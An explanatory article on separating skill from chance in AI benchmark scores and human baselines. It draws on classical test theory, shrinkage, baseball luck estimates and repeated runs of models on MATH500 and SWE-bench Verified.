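# Separating skill from chance in AI benchmark items and human baselines

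## How a score mixes skill and chance

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of items (questions, tasks or game levels) on which researchers score AI models to compare them with one another and often with people. The human baseline is the result from a group of people who attempt the same items. Both results depend partly on ability and partly on chance, such as a lucky guess, a slip or an arbitrary choice early in a long task. Psychologists have worked on separating the two since the early twentieth century, and the theory they developed, classical test theory, applies to AI models with few changes.

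Suppose ten people of equal ability take a 20-item test, and each has a 50% chance of getting any item right. Items like these, which the same person would sometimes pass and sometimes fail, are stochastic. Over many sittings, everyone would average 10. In a single sitting, the scores have a standard deviation of about 2.2, and the top score is 13.4 on average, about a third above the mean. If all ten take the test again, the first winner's expected score is 10, and that person is no more likely than anyone else to come top.

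Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, opens with a similar imagined case. A team ranks ten language models on a reasoning benchmark. The next day a colleague repeats the evaluation with a slightly different prompt and a different random seed, and the top two models change places, even though the models themselves haven't changed. Groups of models or people do differ in ability, so the practical problem is to find out how much of the spread in their scores comes from those differences.

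### The true-score model

Classical test theory starts from one equation:

X = T + E

X is the observed score, T the true score and E the error. The true score is the average that a test-taker would get over endless repetitions of the test, which means that the errors of any one test-taker average out to zero by definition. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, warn against reading more into it. A true score is no hidden essence of ability, and its value depends on what the investigator counts as a repetition. If a repetition means the same items on another day, a person who happened to get congenial items keeps that advantage, and it belongs to T. If a repetition means a fresh set of similar items, the same advantage is luck and belongs to E. (For AI models the corresponding terms are prediction noise and data noise, which the reruns of MATH500 and SWE-bench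 Verified discussed below pull apart.)

Nobody can observe T or E for a single person. Across a group, however, their variances can be separated, because variances add. Take one test-taker's true score and error, and write t and e for their distances from the respective group averages. The observed score then lies t + e from its own average, and the square of that distance is t² + e² + 2te. Averaged over the group, the first two terms are the variance of the true scores and the variance of the errors. The third vanishes when the two are independent: strong test-takers are as likely to have bad luck as good, and so are weak ones, so the positive products cancel the negative ones. What remains is

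Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E)

Standard deviations do not add in this way. If true scores have a standard deviation of 3 and errors have a standard deviation of 4, observed scores have a standard deviation of 5, not 7.

Reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = 1 − Var(E) / Var(X)

Reliability runs from 0, where all the differences between scores are luck, to 1, where none are. It also equals the correlation between two runs of equivalent tests, because the runs share only the true scores, so the most direct way to estimate it is to test everyone twice and correlate the results. Where a second run is impossible, as with a finished sports season, analysts calculate how much variance luck alone would produce and compare it with the variance in the league table. Connerly's *Quantifying Skill in Sports with True Score Theory* does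 this for four sports, and the baseball standings in the next section illustrate the method.

Reliability depends on both the test and the group taking it. The 20-item test above has a reliability of 0 for ten equally skilled people, but the same items could have a high reliability in a group that ranged from beginners to experts. Benchmarks, however, often report one reliability figure for a mixed population of models. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that once the strongest models pass almost every item, the benchmark can hardly distinguish between them, even if it remains reliable for the population as a whole.

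Reliability can also be used to calculate an error bar. The standard deviation of the errors is the standard deviation of the observed scores multiplied by √(1 − reliability). In the Stanford chapter's example, benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90, so each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Two models within about 3 points of each other could therefore swap ranks on the next run, even though a reliability of 0.90 would be considered good for most tests.

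A highly reliable test may still fail to measure what its makers intend, in which case it is not valid. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is perfectly reliable. Lee and Harris mention a test of computation on which verbal skill affects the scores. Good readers have the same advantage at every sitting, so the advantage counts as true-score variance and, if it affects reliability at all, raises it. A benchmark could reach a reliability of 0.95 by consistently measuring which models had seen the questions in their training data. In this kind of analysis, "skill" can only mean the part of a score that repeats, and rerunning the benchmark cannot show whether that part is reasoning, reading or memorization.

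### Shrinkage and regression to the mean

The obvious estimate of someone's true score is the score they got. When the group's average and the test's reliability are known, there is usually a better one:

estimated true score = group mean + reliability × (observed score − group mean)

This formula is named after the psychologist Truman Kelley, and statisticians call the adjustment shrinkage. The best straight-line prediction of T from X has a slope equal to the covariance of T and X divided by the variance of X. Because the errors are unrelated to the true scores, that covariance equals the variance of T, so the slope is the variance of T divided by the variance of X, which is the reliability. With a group mean of 60 and a reliability of 0.5, a score of 80 becomes an estimate of 70. At a reliability of 1 the estimate equals the observed score, and at 0 everyone gets the group mean, which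 is the right answer for the ten equal people.

Regression to the mean is the same formula applied to a second run. The new score is the old true score plus a new error, which averages zero whatever happened the first time. So the expected retest score is the estimated true score: 70 for the person who scored 80, and 50 for a person who scored 40, even if nothing about either person has changed. Lee and Harris state that errors average zero in any subgroup unless someone picks the subgroup by its observed scores. The top scorers are such a subgroup, and their errors were, on the whole, positive. Scores across the whole group don't become less spread out on the second run, because other people have good luck and take the top places. A developer who changes a prompt only after a bad result will on average see an improvement even if the change did nothing.

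Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, describes the drawbacks of the adjustment. Shrunken estimates have smaller errors on average over the group, but they are biased for a particular individual. With an observed standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.5, the typical error falls from about 7.1 points to 5. However, someone whose true score is 80 would average 80 over many runs, while their shrunken estimates would average 70. The estimate also depends on the choice of group. An observed score of 80 becomes 77.5 instead of 70 if the test-taker belongs to a group of professionals with a mean of 75 and the same reliability. Shrinking two groups toward different means can also change the ranking, which shrinking everyone toward one mean does not, so an analyst who compares models with experts has to say which mean applies to whom.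 Shrinkage is most justified when the group is a natural one and the question is about the typical member with a given score.

### What more items buy

Luck partly cancels over many items, and skill accumulates. If a test becomes k times as long with items of the same quality, each true score is multiplied by k and the variance of the true scores by k². The errors are independent from one part to the next, so their variance grows only by a factor of k. Putting the two into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

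new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

A 50-item benchmark with a reliability of 0.80 would reach 0.89 at 100 items and 0.94 at 200. The returns diminish quickly. Raising reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 takes four times as many items, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 takes nine times as many. The formula also explains why long benchmarks can rank models fairly steadily even though a single item is nearly useless for ranking them. In a simulation in the Stanford chapter, one graded answer had a reliability of about 0.09, which by the formula gives roughly 0.91 for 100 answers.

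The formula makes a strong assumption that the added items are as good as the existing ones. Adding poor items to a good test raises reliability less than the formula predicts and can even lower it. Repeated runs on the same items can't fully replace new items, because they average out the variation between runs but not the luck in which items were chosen.

### Hard, stochastic and faulty items

Some items add more chance variation to a score than others. Let p be the probability that a particular test-taker passes a particular item on any given run. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of the results over many runs is p(1 − p), which is the item noise. It is 0 when the test-taker always passes or always fails, 0.09 when p is 0.9, and highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5.

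A hard item demands more ability than most test-takers have, so most of them fail it. It may be free of noise, with weak test-takers failing every time and strong ones passing every time. On a stochastic item, a single test-taker's probability of passing, p, is well between 0 and 1. A faulty item has a defect, such as an incorrect answer key or a bug in the grading program, so a good answer does not reliably earn the point. Faulty items can also be free of noise, since a test-taker who always answers correctly will always fail if the key is wrong. An item can be hard for the group as a whole and stochastic for the few people whose ability is just about sufficient.

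When a test-taker fails an item once, the item may have been out of reach, the test-taker may have had an even chance and lost, or the answer may have been right and the key wrong. A test-taker with an even chance on each attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten straight failures practically rule out that explanation. Distinguishing a hard item from a faulty one requires results from other test-takers. Those who pass a hard item tend to do well on the rest of the test. If strong test-takers fail an item and weak ones pass it, Stanford AIMS Lab advises suspecting a reversed key, an ambiguous question or a grading error.

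Running many test-takers once each is not enough to separate skill from chance. The Stanford chapter shows that with only one response per model and item, we can't distinguish a model's particular strength on that item, for example from having memorized the question, from a lucky guess. Only repeated runs of the same model on the same item can separate the two. Most published benchmark results consist of a single run, which limits what we can conclude about individual items.

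### The best of several

Some human baselines are the score of the best person tested, or of the best few, rather than a typical person's score. Such a baseline rises as more people are tested, even if the added people are no more able than the first.

The size of the rise is easy to calculate when scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The expected best of n independent draws, in standard deviations above the mean, is

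n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

where the integral runs over all values of x. Here φ(x) is the probability density of one draw at x, Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that all the other draws fall below x, and the factor n is there because any of the draws may be the best. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general version for the second best, the third best and so on. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, tabulates the expected distance between the highest and the lowest draw, which is twice the expected lead of the best because the bell curve is symmetrical. For ten draws the distance is 3.078, and half of it is 1.54.

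| Result used as the baseline | Expected lead over the mean (SD) | Luck in that lead at reliability 0.5 | Luck in that lead at reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Best of 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Best of 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Best of 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Second best of 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The last two columns come from the shrinkage formula, which applies to winners as well as everyone else. On average, the winner's true lead over the mean equals the observed lead times the reliability. The rest of the observed lead, a share equal to 1 − reliability, is luck. Using the second best of ten instead of the best lowers the baseline by about half a standard deviation but doesn't change the share of the lead that is luck.

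If a human baseline is the best score among ten people from a population with a mean score of 60, an observed standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.5, its expected value is 60 + 1.54 × 10 = 75.4. On a retest, the same person's expected score is 60 + 0.5 × 15.4 = 67.7. On average, 7.7 of the 15.4 points above the population mean reflect the top scorer's greater ability, and the other 7.7 are due to chance and would disappear on a retest. A model with a true score of 70 would usually score below this baseline, even though it is probably better than the person who set it. The top scorer is often not the most able of the ten, whose true score would average about 70.9. These figures assume a normal distribution, and the inflation is smaller when many scores are close to the maximum.

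A best-of-n baseline can also come from n attempts by one person. Apart from practice or fatigue, the person's ability is the same in every attempt, so their best score exceeds their average only by luck. In the group just described, the errors have a standard deviation of about 7.1 points, so someone who reports the best of three attempts will exceed their own true score by 6 points on average.

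## Baseball standings: estimating how much of a record is luck

Tom Tango, a pseudonymous baseball analyst, has often explained how to subtract the effect of luck from the spread of a season's Major League Baseball standings. *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reproduces his instructions along with a derivation by Phil Birnbaum, another baseball analyst.

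### Subtracting the coin flips

If every game were a fair coin flip, a team's winning percentage over g games would have a variance of 0.25/g. For a 162-game season, the standard deviation is √(0.25/162), or about 0.039, which is 6.4 wins. The real winning percentages, for all teams that played at least 160 games in a season up to 2009, had a standard deviation of 0.070, or 11.3 wins. Because variances add, what remains after the subtraction is talent:

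talent variance = 0.070² − 0.039² ≈ 0.0034

The standard deviation of talent is therefore about 0.058, or 9.4 wins. Luck accounts for a little under a third of the variance in the standings, so the reliability of a full-season record is about 0.69.

The coin doesn't have to be exactly fair, because even a very good team that wins 60% of its games has 96% of the luck variance of an average team. Several readers of the post raised a more serious objection, that injuries and bad bounces have causes, so "luck" may just be a name for whatever the analyst didn't measure. The analysts replied that they use the word for variation that nobody has a practical way to predict, and that they estimate its size from the coin-flip model, not from regression residuals. Everything beyond the coin-flip spread therefore counts as talent, including an easy schedule or a season-long injury.

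### Adding 74 average games

To estimate a team's talent, Tango adds 74 games of average play, 37 wins and 37 losses, to its record. A team that finishes 100–62 becomes 137–99, a winning percentage of .581, equivalent to 94 wins in a full season. A team that starts 2–6 becomes 39–43, or .476, equivalent to 77 wins. Birnbaum had expected a short record to need fewer added games than a long one, but the algebra showed that the number is always the same.

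Let t² be the variance of talent. The reliability of a record over g games is t² / (t² + 0.25/g), which we can rearrange as

reliability = g / (g + K), where K = 0.25 / t²

K depends only on the spread of talent. Putting this reliability into the shrinkage formula, for a team with W wins and a league average of 0.5, gives

0.5 + g/(g + K) × (W/g − 0.5) = (W + K/2) / (g + K)

The right-hand side is the team's winning percentage after adding K games to its record, half of them wins. With t = 0.058, K is 74. After 74 games, luck and talent contribute equally to the standings, so reliability is 0.5. A team that starts 6–2 has a higher winning percentage than one that finishes 100–62, but the 6–2 team's estimated talent is only .524.

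Palmer (2017), in *Calculating Skill and Luck in Major League Baseball*, made the same subtraction with data from 1871 to 2016 and put the break-even point at 81 games, based on a talent spread of about 9 wins since 1971. Adding 81 games instead of 74 lowers the full-season estimate for the 100-win team by less than half a win. Palmer also checked the coin-flip figure by simulating 1,000 seasons with equal teams and got a standard deviation of 6.35 wins.

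Palmer then compared simulated teams with real ones. In a simulation with a talent spread of 9 wins, teams that won 89 to 91 games had a true level of 86.5 wins on average. Real teams with those records since 1901 won an average of 86.6 games the next year. Palmer concludes that regression to the mean in baseball is simply due to luck. This conclusion is probably too strong, because the talent spread was about 13 wins in the first half of the twentieth century. Luck alone would have pulled teams from that period back less, so some of the decline must have come from real changes in the teams.

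Even after 162 games, the best team is often not in first place. When Palmer simulated 5,000 seasons of a single 30-team league, the most talented team finished first in 40% of them. With the league structure and eight-team playoffs then in use, it won the championship in 22% of seasons.

The number of games to add also varies within baseball. The first three columns of figures below are Palmer's standard deviations, in wins, and the last two are calculated from them.

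| Seasons | Observed spread | Luck | Talent | Luck share of variance | Average games to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1901–1910 | 16.5 | 6.1 | 15.3 | 14% | 23 |
| 1931–1940 | 15.0 | 6.2 | 13.7 | 17% | 31 |
| 1961–1970 | 12.9 | 6.4 | 11.2 | 24% | 52 |
| 1981–1990 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 39% | 101 |
| 2011–2016 | 11.0 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 34% | 82 |

The amount of luck in a season barely changed over the century, but luck's share of the variance in teams' records more than doubled because the teams became more evenly matched.

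Talent can also change during measurement. FanGraphs' *Regression with Changing Talent Levels* simulates eleven hitters whose ability drifts a little every day. Estimating their ability for the immediate future requires adding about 800 plate appearances of average hitting to each hitter's record. For the next 100 days, the number rises to about 850 because players at the extremes tend to drift back toward the middle. An AI model has the same problem if its developer updates it during the evaluation, but not if the version is fixed.

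Some readers objected to adding average games because they saw no reason why other players' results should lower the estimate for Barry Bonds, one of the best hitters in baseball. In *Tango's 11 points to think about*, TangoTiger (2004) replied that players with above-average records have, on the whole, had more good luck than bad, and that the adjustment is small for anyone with a long record. After 1,800 plate appearances, it is only 10% of the distance to the mean. Tango agreed that an analyst could use the average of players of similar age and experience instead of the league average. Participants also noted that the rule is exact only if both talent and luck follow a bell curve. Major league talent may look more like the upper tail of one, with many mediocre players and a few great ones.

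### Predicting batting averages

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested shrinkage on baseball players. They used the batting averages (hits divided by at-bats) of 18 players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict each player's average over the rest of the season.

They used the James–Stein estimator, which Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961. After a transformation that gives every player's average a luck variance of about 1, the estimate is

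group mean + (1 − (k − 3)/V) × (observed value − group mean)

Here k is the number of players and V is the sum of their squared distances from the group mean. If all 18 players had been equally good, V would have averaged 17. It was about 19, so the players' early averages varied only slightly more than they would have from luck alone. The estimated luck share, (k − 3)/V, was 0.791. Each prediction therefore kept only 21% of the player's distance from the mean. The early averages ranged from .156 to .400, and the predictions ranged from .239 to .290.

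On the transformed scale, the early averages had a total squared error of 17.56. The James–Stein estimates had a total of 5.01, smaller by a factor of 3.5, and were closer to the later averages for 15 of the 18 players. The later averages also contain some luck, which adds to both errors, so Efron and Morris expected the real advantage to be larger.

One of the three exceptions was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris included on purpose as an unusually good hitter. Clemente began at .400 and hit .346 for the rest of the season. The shrunken estimate of .290 was slightly further off than the original average. Efron and Morris also tried limiting how far any estimate could move, which gave .351 for Clemente and still reduced the total error by a factor of three. James and Stein had proved that with three or more averages, their estimator has a lower expected total error than the raw averages,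 whatever the true values are. The guarantee applies only to the total, and with 18 players, the expected squared error for one unusual player can be more than four times that of the raw average.

### Comparing a league with equal teams

Coin flips are a poor model of soccer, where matches can end in a draw, a win earns three points, and the home team has a clear advantage. Aoki, Assunção and Vaz de Melo (2017), in *Luck is Hard to Beat*, replaced them with an imaginary league in which all teams are equally good and only playing at home matters. They took the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win from each season's results, and calculated how much the final points would vary. Their coefficient is

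φ = (s² − σ²) / s²

where s² is the variance of the real final points and σ² is the variance in the league of equal teams. This is again an estimate of reliability. To decide whether a season differed from pure luck, they simulated many seasons of the equal league and checked whether the real φ fell within the range that contained 95% of the simulated ones.

Aoki and colleagues applied this measure to 1,503 seasons from 198 leagues in four sports. Basketball had the highest values, followed by volleyball, soccer and handball. No basketball league was compatible with pure luck, but about 7% of soccer seasons and 18% of handball seasons were. Aoki and colleagues attribute the difference to scoring. A soccer match has fewer than three goals on average, so one lucky event can decide it, while a basketball game has many baskets, so luck can even out. *How often does the best team win?* (2017)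 modeled team strength in the four major North American leagues over a decade and also found the widest spread of talent in basketball. It found that results in hockey and baseball were notably random.

The exact values are less certain. Aoki and colleagues report φ above 0.95 in every season of the National Basketball Association (NBA), but Palmer's figures for the NBA in 2010–2016 imply about 0.88. Home advantage is too small to explain the difference.

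Aoki and colleagues also removed teams one at a time, always taking the one furthest from the average, until the remaining teams' results were compatible with pure luck. In Spain's top soccer division, they had to remove an average of only 3.2 of the 20 teams. Real Madrid was among them in all ten seasons and Barcelona in nine. In the NBA, they had to remove between 17 and 25 of the 30 teams. Much of the evidence for skill in the Spanish league therefore came from two clubs, though the remaining teams weren't necessarily equal, because differences are harder to detect in a smaller league.

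### Comparing the first half with the second

*Luck and the Law* (Getty, Li and colleagues, 2018) studied fantasy sports, in which participants choose imaginary teams of real athletes and score points based on how those athletes perform. US gambling law often depends on whether skill or chance predominates in a game. The company FanDuel supplied part of the funding and data from its 2013/14 and 2014/15 seasons, but had no editorial control over the paper.

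A coin-flip model wasn't necessary, because the data allowed a direct retest. For each participant, Getty and colleagues compared the share of contests won in the first half of the season with the share won in the second. On a graph with one half on each axis, differences in skill spread the points along the diagonal, and luck scatters them in every direction. The metric is

R* = 1 − B/A

where A is the variance along the diagonal and B is the variance across it. B contains only luck. If everyone enters the same number of contests, A is B plus twice the variance of skill, and R* works out to be the reliability of the full-season record. It is therefore close to what Tango and Aoki and colleagues estimate, but it relies on people's results repeating instead of a theoretical model of luck.

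The results clearly differed from pure chance. Participants with the fewest entries won 48% of the time on average, and those with the most won 61%. People tend to quit after a run of losses, which makes short-term participants' records look worse than their ability, so Getty and colleagues first dropped everyone's last five games to correct for this. In a separate test, real participants' teams beat randomly assembled ones at rates ranging from 62% in hockey to 95% in basketball.

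R* also rose with the number of games played. In fantasy basketball, it passed 0.5 among people who had played at least about 5 games. The thresholds for fantasy baseball, football and hockey were about 20, 25 and 40 games. Getty and colleagues point out that organizers can increase the role of luck by grouping players of similar ability, without changing a game's rules.

### From games to benchmark items

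To apply the baseball method to a benchmark, we can treat models as teams and items as games. An average model rarely passes exactly half the items, so the luck variance becomes p(1 − p)/n, where p is the average share of items passed and n is the number of items.

Suppose a varied group of models averages 70% on a 500-item benchmark, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 2 points, so it accounts for 17% of the variance. The equivalent of Tango's rule is to add 101 items with a pass rate of 70% to each model's results, which lowers a score of 80% to 78.3%. If the comparison includes only the leading models, and they average 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points, luck accounts for 80% of the variance and the rule requires adding 2,000 items.

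Both luck shares are probably too high, because the models all answer the same items. Baseball teams mostly play different games, so their luck is mostly independent. But if a benchmark happens to contain unusually easy items, every model's score goes up. This shared luck raises the average without widening the gaps between models, so it should not be subtracted from the spread. If the luck in any two models' scores has a correlation of 0.5, we should subtract only half the coin-flip variance, and the luck share among the leading models falls from 80% to 40%. Comparing models item by item accounts for shared luck, as the reruns of MATH500 and SWE-bench Verified will show.

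When the correlation is strong, the observed spread can be smaller than the coin-flip formula predicts, which makes the estimated variance of talent negative. Aoki and colleagues found this in sport too, with a φ of −1.93 for Algeria's top soccer division in 2014–15, when the teams finished much closer together than equal teams normally would. They could not say why. For a benchmark, shared items would be the first explanation to check.

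Differences in difficulty cause another problem. If a model's chance of passing varies from item to item, the average item noise is

p(1 − p) − Var(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is its chance of passing item i and p is the average of those chances. In baseball the correction is small. Palmer estimates that the typical difference in strength in a game, including home advantage and starting pitchers, is about 0.1 in winning probability. A variation of that size lowers the luck variance by only about 4%. On a benchmark, a model could always pass 350 of the 500 items and always fail the other 150. It would score exactly 70% on every run, although the coin-flip formula gives a standard deviation of 2 points. For a single model, that figure is right for a new random sample of items and too high for another run on the same ones. Items can also be related, such as several questions about one document. In that case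 a benchmark contains fewer independent trials than items, and the formula understates the luck in a new sample.

Models also have different strengths. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyzed leaderboards for AI agents, which combine a model with a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. Scores varied more because particular models or scaffolds suited particular tasks than because some were better overall. A new set of tasks could therefore change the ranking even if every agent performed as consistently as before. Whether to count this as luck depends on what we want to generalize to. *AI Cartography* (2026), for example, defines reliability for a ranking based on six benchmarks, and counts as error anything that changes a model's position from one benchmark to another.

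Like reliability in general, a benchmark's luck share depends on which models are included, just as baseball's depends on the decade. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures a benchmark's signal as the largest gap between any two models' scores, divided by the mean score, so including one very weak model increases it. Anyone who reports what share of a benchmark's variance is luck should therefore say which models the figure covers.

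With only a few models, it may be impossible to estimate the share due to luck at all. Tango could use decades of baseball standings, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested only a handful of models, on four benchmarks with four scaffolds. It estimated how far the differences between the models would persist under other benchmarks and scaffolds, and found a reliability of 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.88.

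## Running the same models again: MATH500 and SWE-bench Verified

Researchers can measure item noise directly in an AI model because it can attempt the same item a thousand times with no memory of its earlier attempts. Tango had to calculate how much luck a baseball season should contain, since a team cannot replay a season. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that independent repeats are rarely possible with people either, because they cannot completely forget what they thought the first time.

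Much of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. MATH500 has 500 math problems. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real issues from software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. An agent must resolve each issue by changing the code, and automated tests check whether it succeeded.

### Data noise and prediction noise

When a model answers an item drawn at random from a large pool, the result can vary for two reasons. Some items are harder than others, and the model may answer the same item differently each time. Wang separates them with a standard identity from probability theory:

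total variance = data variance + prediction variance

To get the data variance, we take the model's average result on each item and calculate how much these averages vary across items. The prediction variance is the variance of the model's results on a single item, averaged over all items. In other words, it is the average item noise. If pᵢ is the model's chance of passing item i and p is the average of those chances, the identity for pass/fail items becomes

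p(1 − p) = Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

This rearranges the correction for unequal difficulty from the baseball section. Dividing any of the three variances by the number of items and taking the square root gives the corresponding standard error of the benchmark score.

Someone who only wants to know whether a model would get the same score again on the same items can ignore data noise. Wang's example is a driving test whose questions are public. Most benchmarks, however, are meant to measure a wider ability, so data noise matters even though it never appears when a model repeats the benchmark. Suppose two models answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Both would repeat their scores exactly, but a new set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because each score has a standard deviation of 5 across sets.

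Prediction noise arises mainly because language models choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a list of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Changing the prompt format or how the answer is extracted can add to the noise.

### Estimating item noise from a few runs

Suppose a model attempts an item K times and passes in a share r of the runs. The obvious estimate of the item noise is r(1 − r), but on average this is too low. If the true chance of passing is p, the average of r² is p² + p(1 − p)/K, so the average of r(1 − r) is only (K − 1)/K times p(1 − p). Multiplying by the inverse removes the bias:

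item noise ≈ K/(K − 1) × r(1 − r)

With a single run, the formula divides by zero, as it should, because one result gives no information about how much the next would differ.

Luck also makes items look more different from one another than they are. Even if a model had exactly a 50% chance on every item, it would pass some items 6 times out of 8 and others only twice. On average, the variance of the observed pass rates is too high by the average item noise divided by K, so we subtract that amount:

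data variance ≈ variance of observed pass rates − average item noise / K

Wang calls this the small-K correction. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use the same two estimators.

Here is an example with three items and eight runs of each.

| Item | Passes in 8 runs | Pass rate r | r(1 − r) | Estimated item noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
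| B | 6 | 0.750 | 0.188 | 0.214 |
| C | 1 | 0.125 | 0.109 | 0.125 |

The average item noise is 0.113. The three pass rates have a variance of 0.203 (dividing by 2 instead of 3, for the same reason as with the runs). Subtracting 0.113/8, or 0.014, leaves a data variance of 0.189.

The model's average over the three items is 62.5%. Its standard error would be √(0.113/24), or about 7 percentage points, if we repeated all eight runs on the same items, and √(0.203/3), or 26 points, if we did eight runs on three new items. With only one run per item, the standard errors would be 19 and 32 points. The extra runs make the score on these items much more precise but help much less in predicting the score on others.

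If the model had passed the items 5, 4 and 3 times instead, the pass rates would have had a variance of 0.016, less than the 0.034 we would expect from luck alone. The estimated data variance would be negative, and the runs would provide no evidence that the items differ in difficulty.

Estimates for single items are rough. A model with a 90% chance of passing item A would pass all eight runs 43% of the time, so an item with a noise estimate of 0 may still be noisy. Averages over hundreds of items are much more accurate, but only with the correction, because a bias in the same direction on every item does not average out. Wang tested this on MATH500 by drawing five of about 1,000 stored answers to each question. Without the correction, the estimated data variance of the difference between two models had a typical error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

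### Comparing two models item by item

The usual purpose of a benchmark is to find out which of two models is better. For models A and B, the variance of the difference between their results on an item is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

An unpaired comparison leaves out the last term, the covariance, as if the models had taken different exams. When both models answer the same items, both tend to fail the hard ones, so the covariance is positive and the difference between their scores is less noisy than the unpaired formula implies. This shared luck makes the coin-flip method overstate the role of chance on a benchmark.

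On any given item, the two models' runs are independent, so the covariance comes entirely from differences between items. Pairing reduces data noise but not the prediction noise of either model. The general way to reduce prediction noise is to use more runs.

When each model attempts each pass/fail item once, only the items on which they disagree matter. If A alone passes a items and B alone passes b items, the difference between the models, measured in standard errors, is approximately

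z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

Suppose A passes 315 of 500 items and B passes 300, with 40 items that only A passes and 25 that only B passes. Then z is 15/√65, or 1.9, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96. The unpaired calculation gives only 1.0 for the same results.

Pairing is valid only if both models are tested on the same items. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) requires the same code version, installed software, permissions, time limits and scoring rules. Jarmak rejected the pairing in one planned experiment because one system would have received a transformed copy of the code. Published averages are not enough for a paired comparison, because we can't recover the covariance between the two models' item scores from them.

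### When averaging helps

Wang applied the paired method to every pair of models with similar scores, across many benchmarks. With one run per item, the standard error of the difference between two models can be predicted from their approximate score, p, and the number of items, N. It is about √(p(1 − p)/N), which is also the binomial standard error of one model's score. On a 500-item benchmark with scores near 50%, this is 2.2 points, so two models must differ by about 4.4 points for the difference to be significant at the conventional 5% level.

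Wang explains the pattern with a beta distribution of pass chances, which fits the data well. The distribution is U-shaped, so a model almost always passes or almost always fails most items. Under this distribution, item noise makes up exactly half of a model's total variance of p(1 − p). If two models have equal pass chances on each item, the data variance of their difference is zero, and the item noise of the two models adds up to p(1 − p).

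On MATH500, where Wang had about 1,000 answers per question, the prediction noise in paired comparisons was around twice the data noise, measured in standard errors. Averaging over several runs can therefore remove most of the noise in the difference between two models' scores. The following figures from Wang show how much averaging helps on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, for typical pairs of models with scores near 50%.

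| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference that passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The balance between the two kinds of noise depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, another coding benchmark, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, although the total was about the same at both.

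Developers often judge a training method by plotting benchmark scores during training and checking whether one curve stays above another. In theory this is unsound, because every point on the curves comes from the same items, so the plot shows no data noise. Wang examined two training runs, A and B, that started from the same model and were tested on SWE-bench Verified. B's curve stayed above A's throughout. To see whether the result would hold for other items, Wang used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 500 items from the benchmark at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the scores. In the unpaired version, A scored higher in many draws. The paired version gave a z-score of 1.7, and averaging each item's results over five consecutive training checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

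In this example, the data noise of the difference was about a sixth of the prediction noise, so the curves were a fair guide. With that ratio, averaging five results should roughly double the z-score, as it did. But two versions of one model are unusually similar, and the data noise between unrelated models is likely to be larger.

More runs narrow the error bar on a single model's score much less. Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs each at a temperature of 0.3. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Even unlimited runs would narrow the error bar for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Wang's larger gains come from paired comparisons, which remove most of the variation in difficulty before averaging. The low temperature probably also left less item noise to remove, and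 Zhou and colleagues caution that their figures apply to one benchmark at one temperature.

They also warn against treating all 495 results for a model (99 problems, five runs each) as independent trials. This makes the error bar about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for another run on the same problems.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) shows that, for a fixed total number of runs, using as many different items as possible gives the most precise score. Repeating items makes sense when no more are available or when new ones are expensive. On Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, repetition becomes worthwhile once writing and checking a new problem costs more than about 3.5 model runs. They still recommend a pilot with two or three runs per item, because researchers cannot otherwise estimate the item noise.

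### Sixty thousand attempts at SWE-bench Verified

An agent working on a software problem takes many steps, and each step depends on the earlier ones, so a small chance difference can change the whole attempt. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total.

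The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. Ten draws from a bell curve with that standard deviation would span 4.6 points on average, so gaps of this size need no special explanation.

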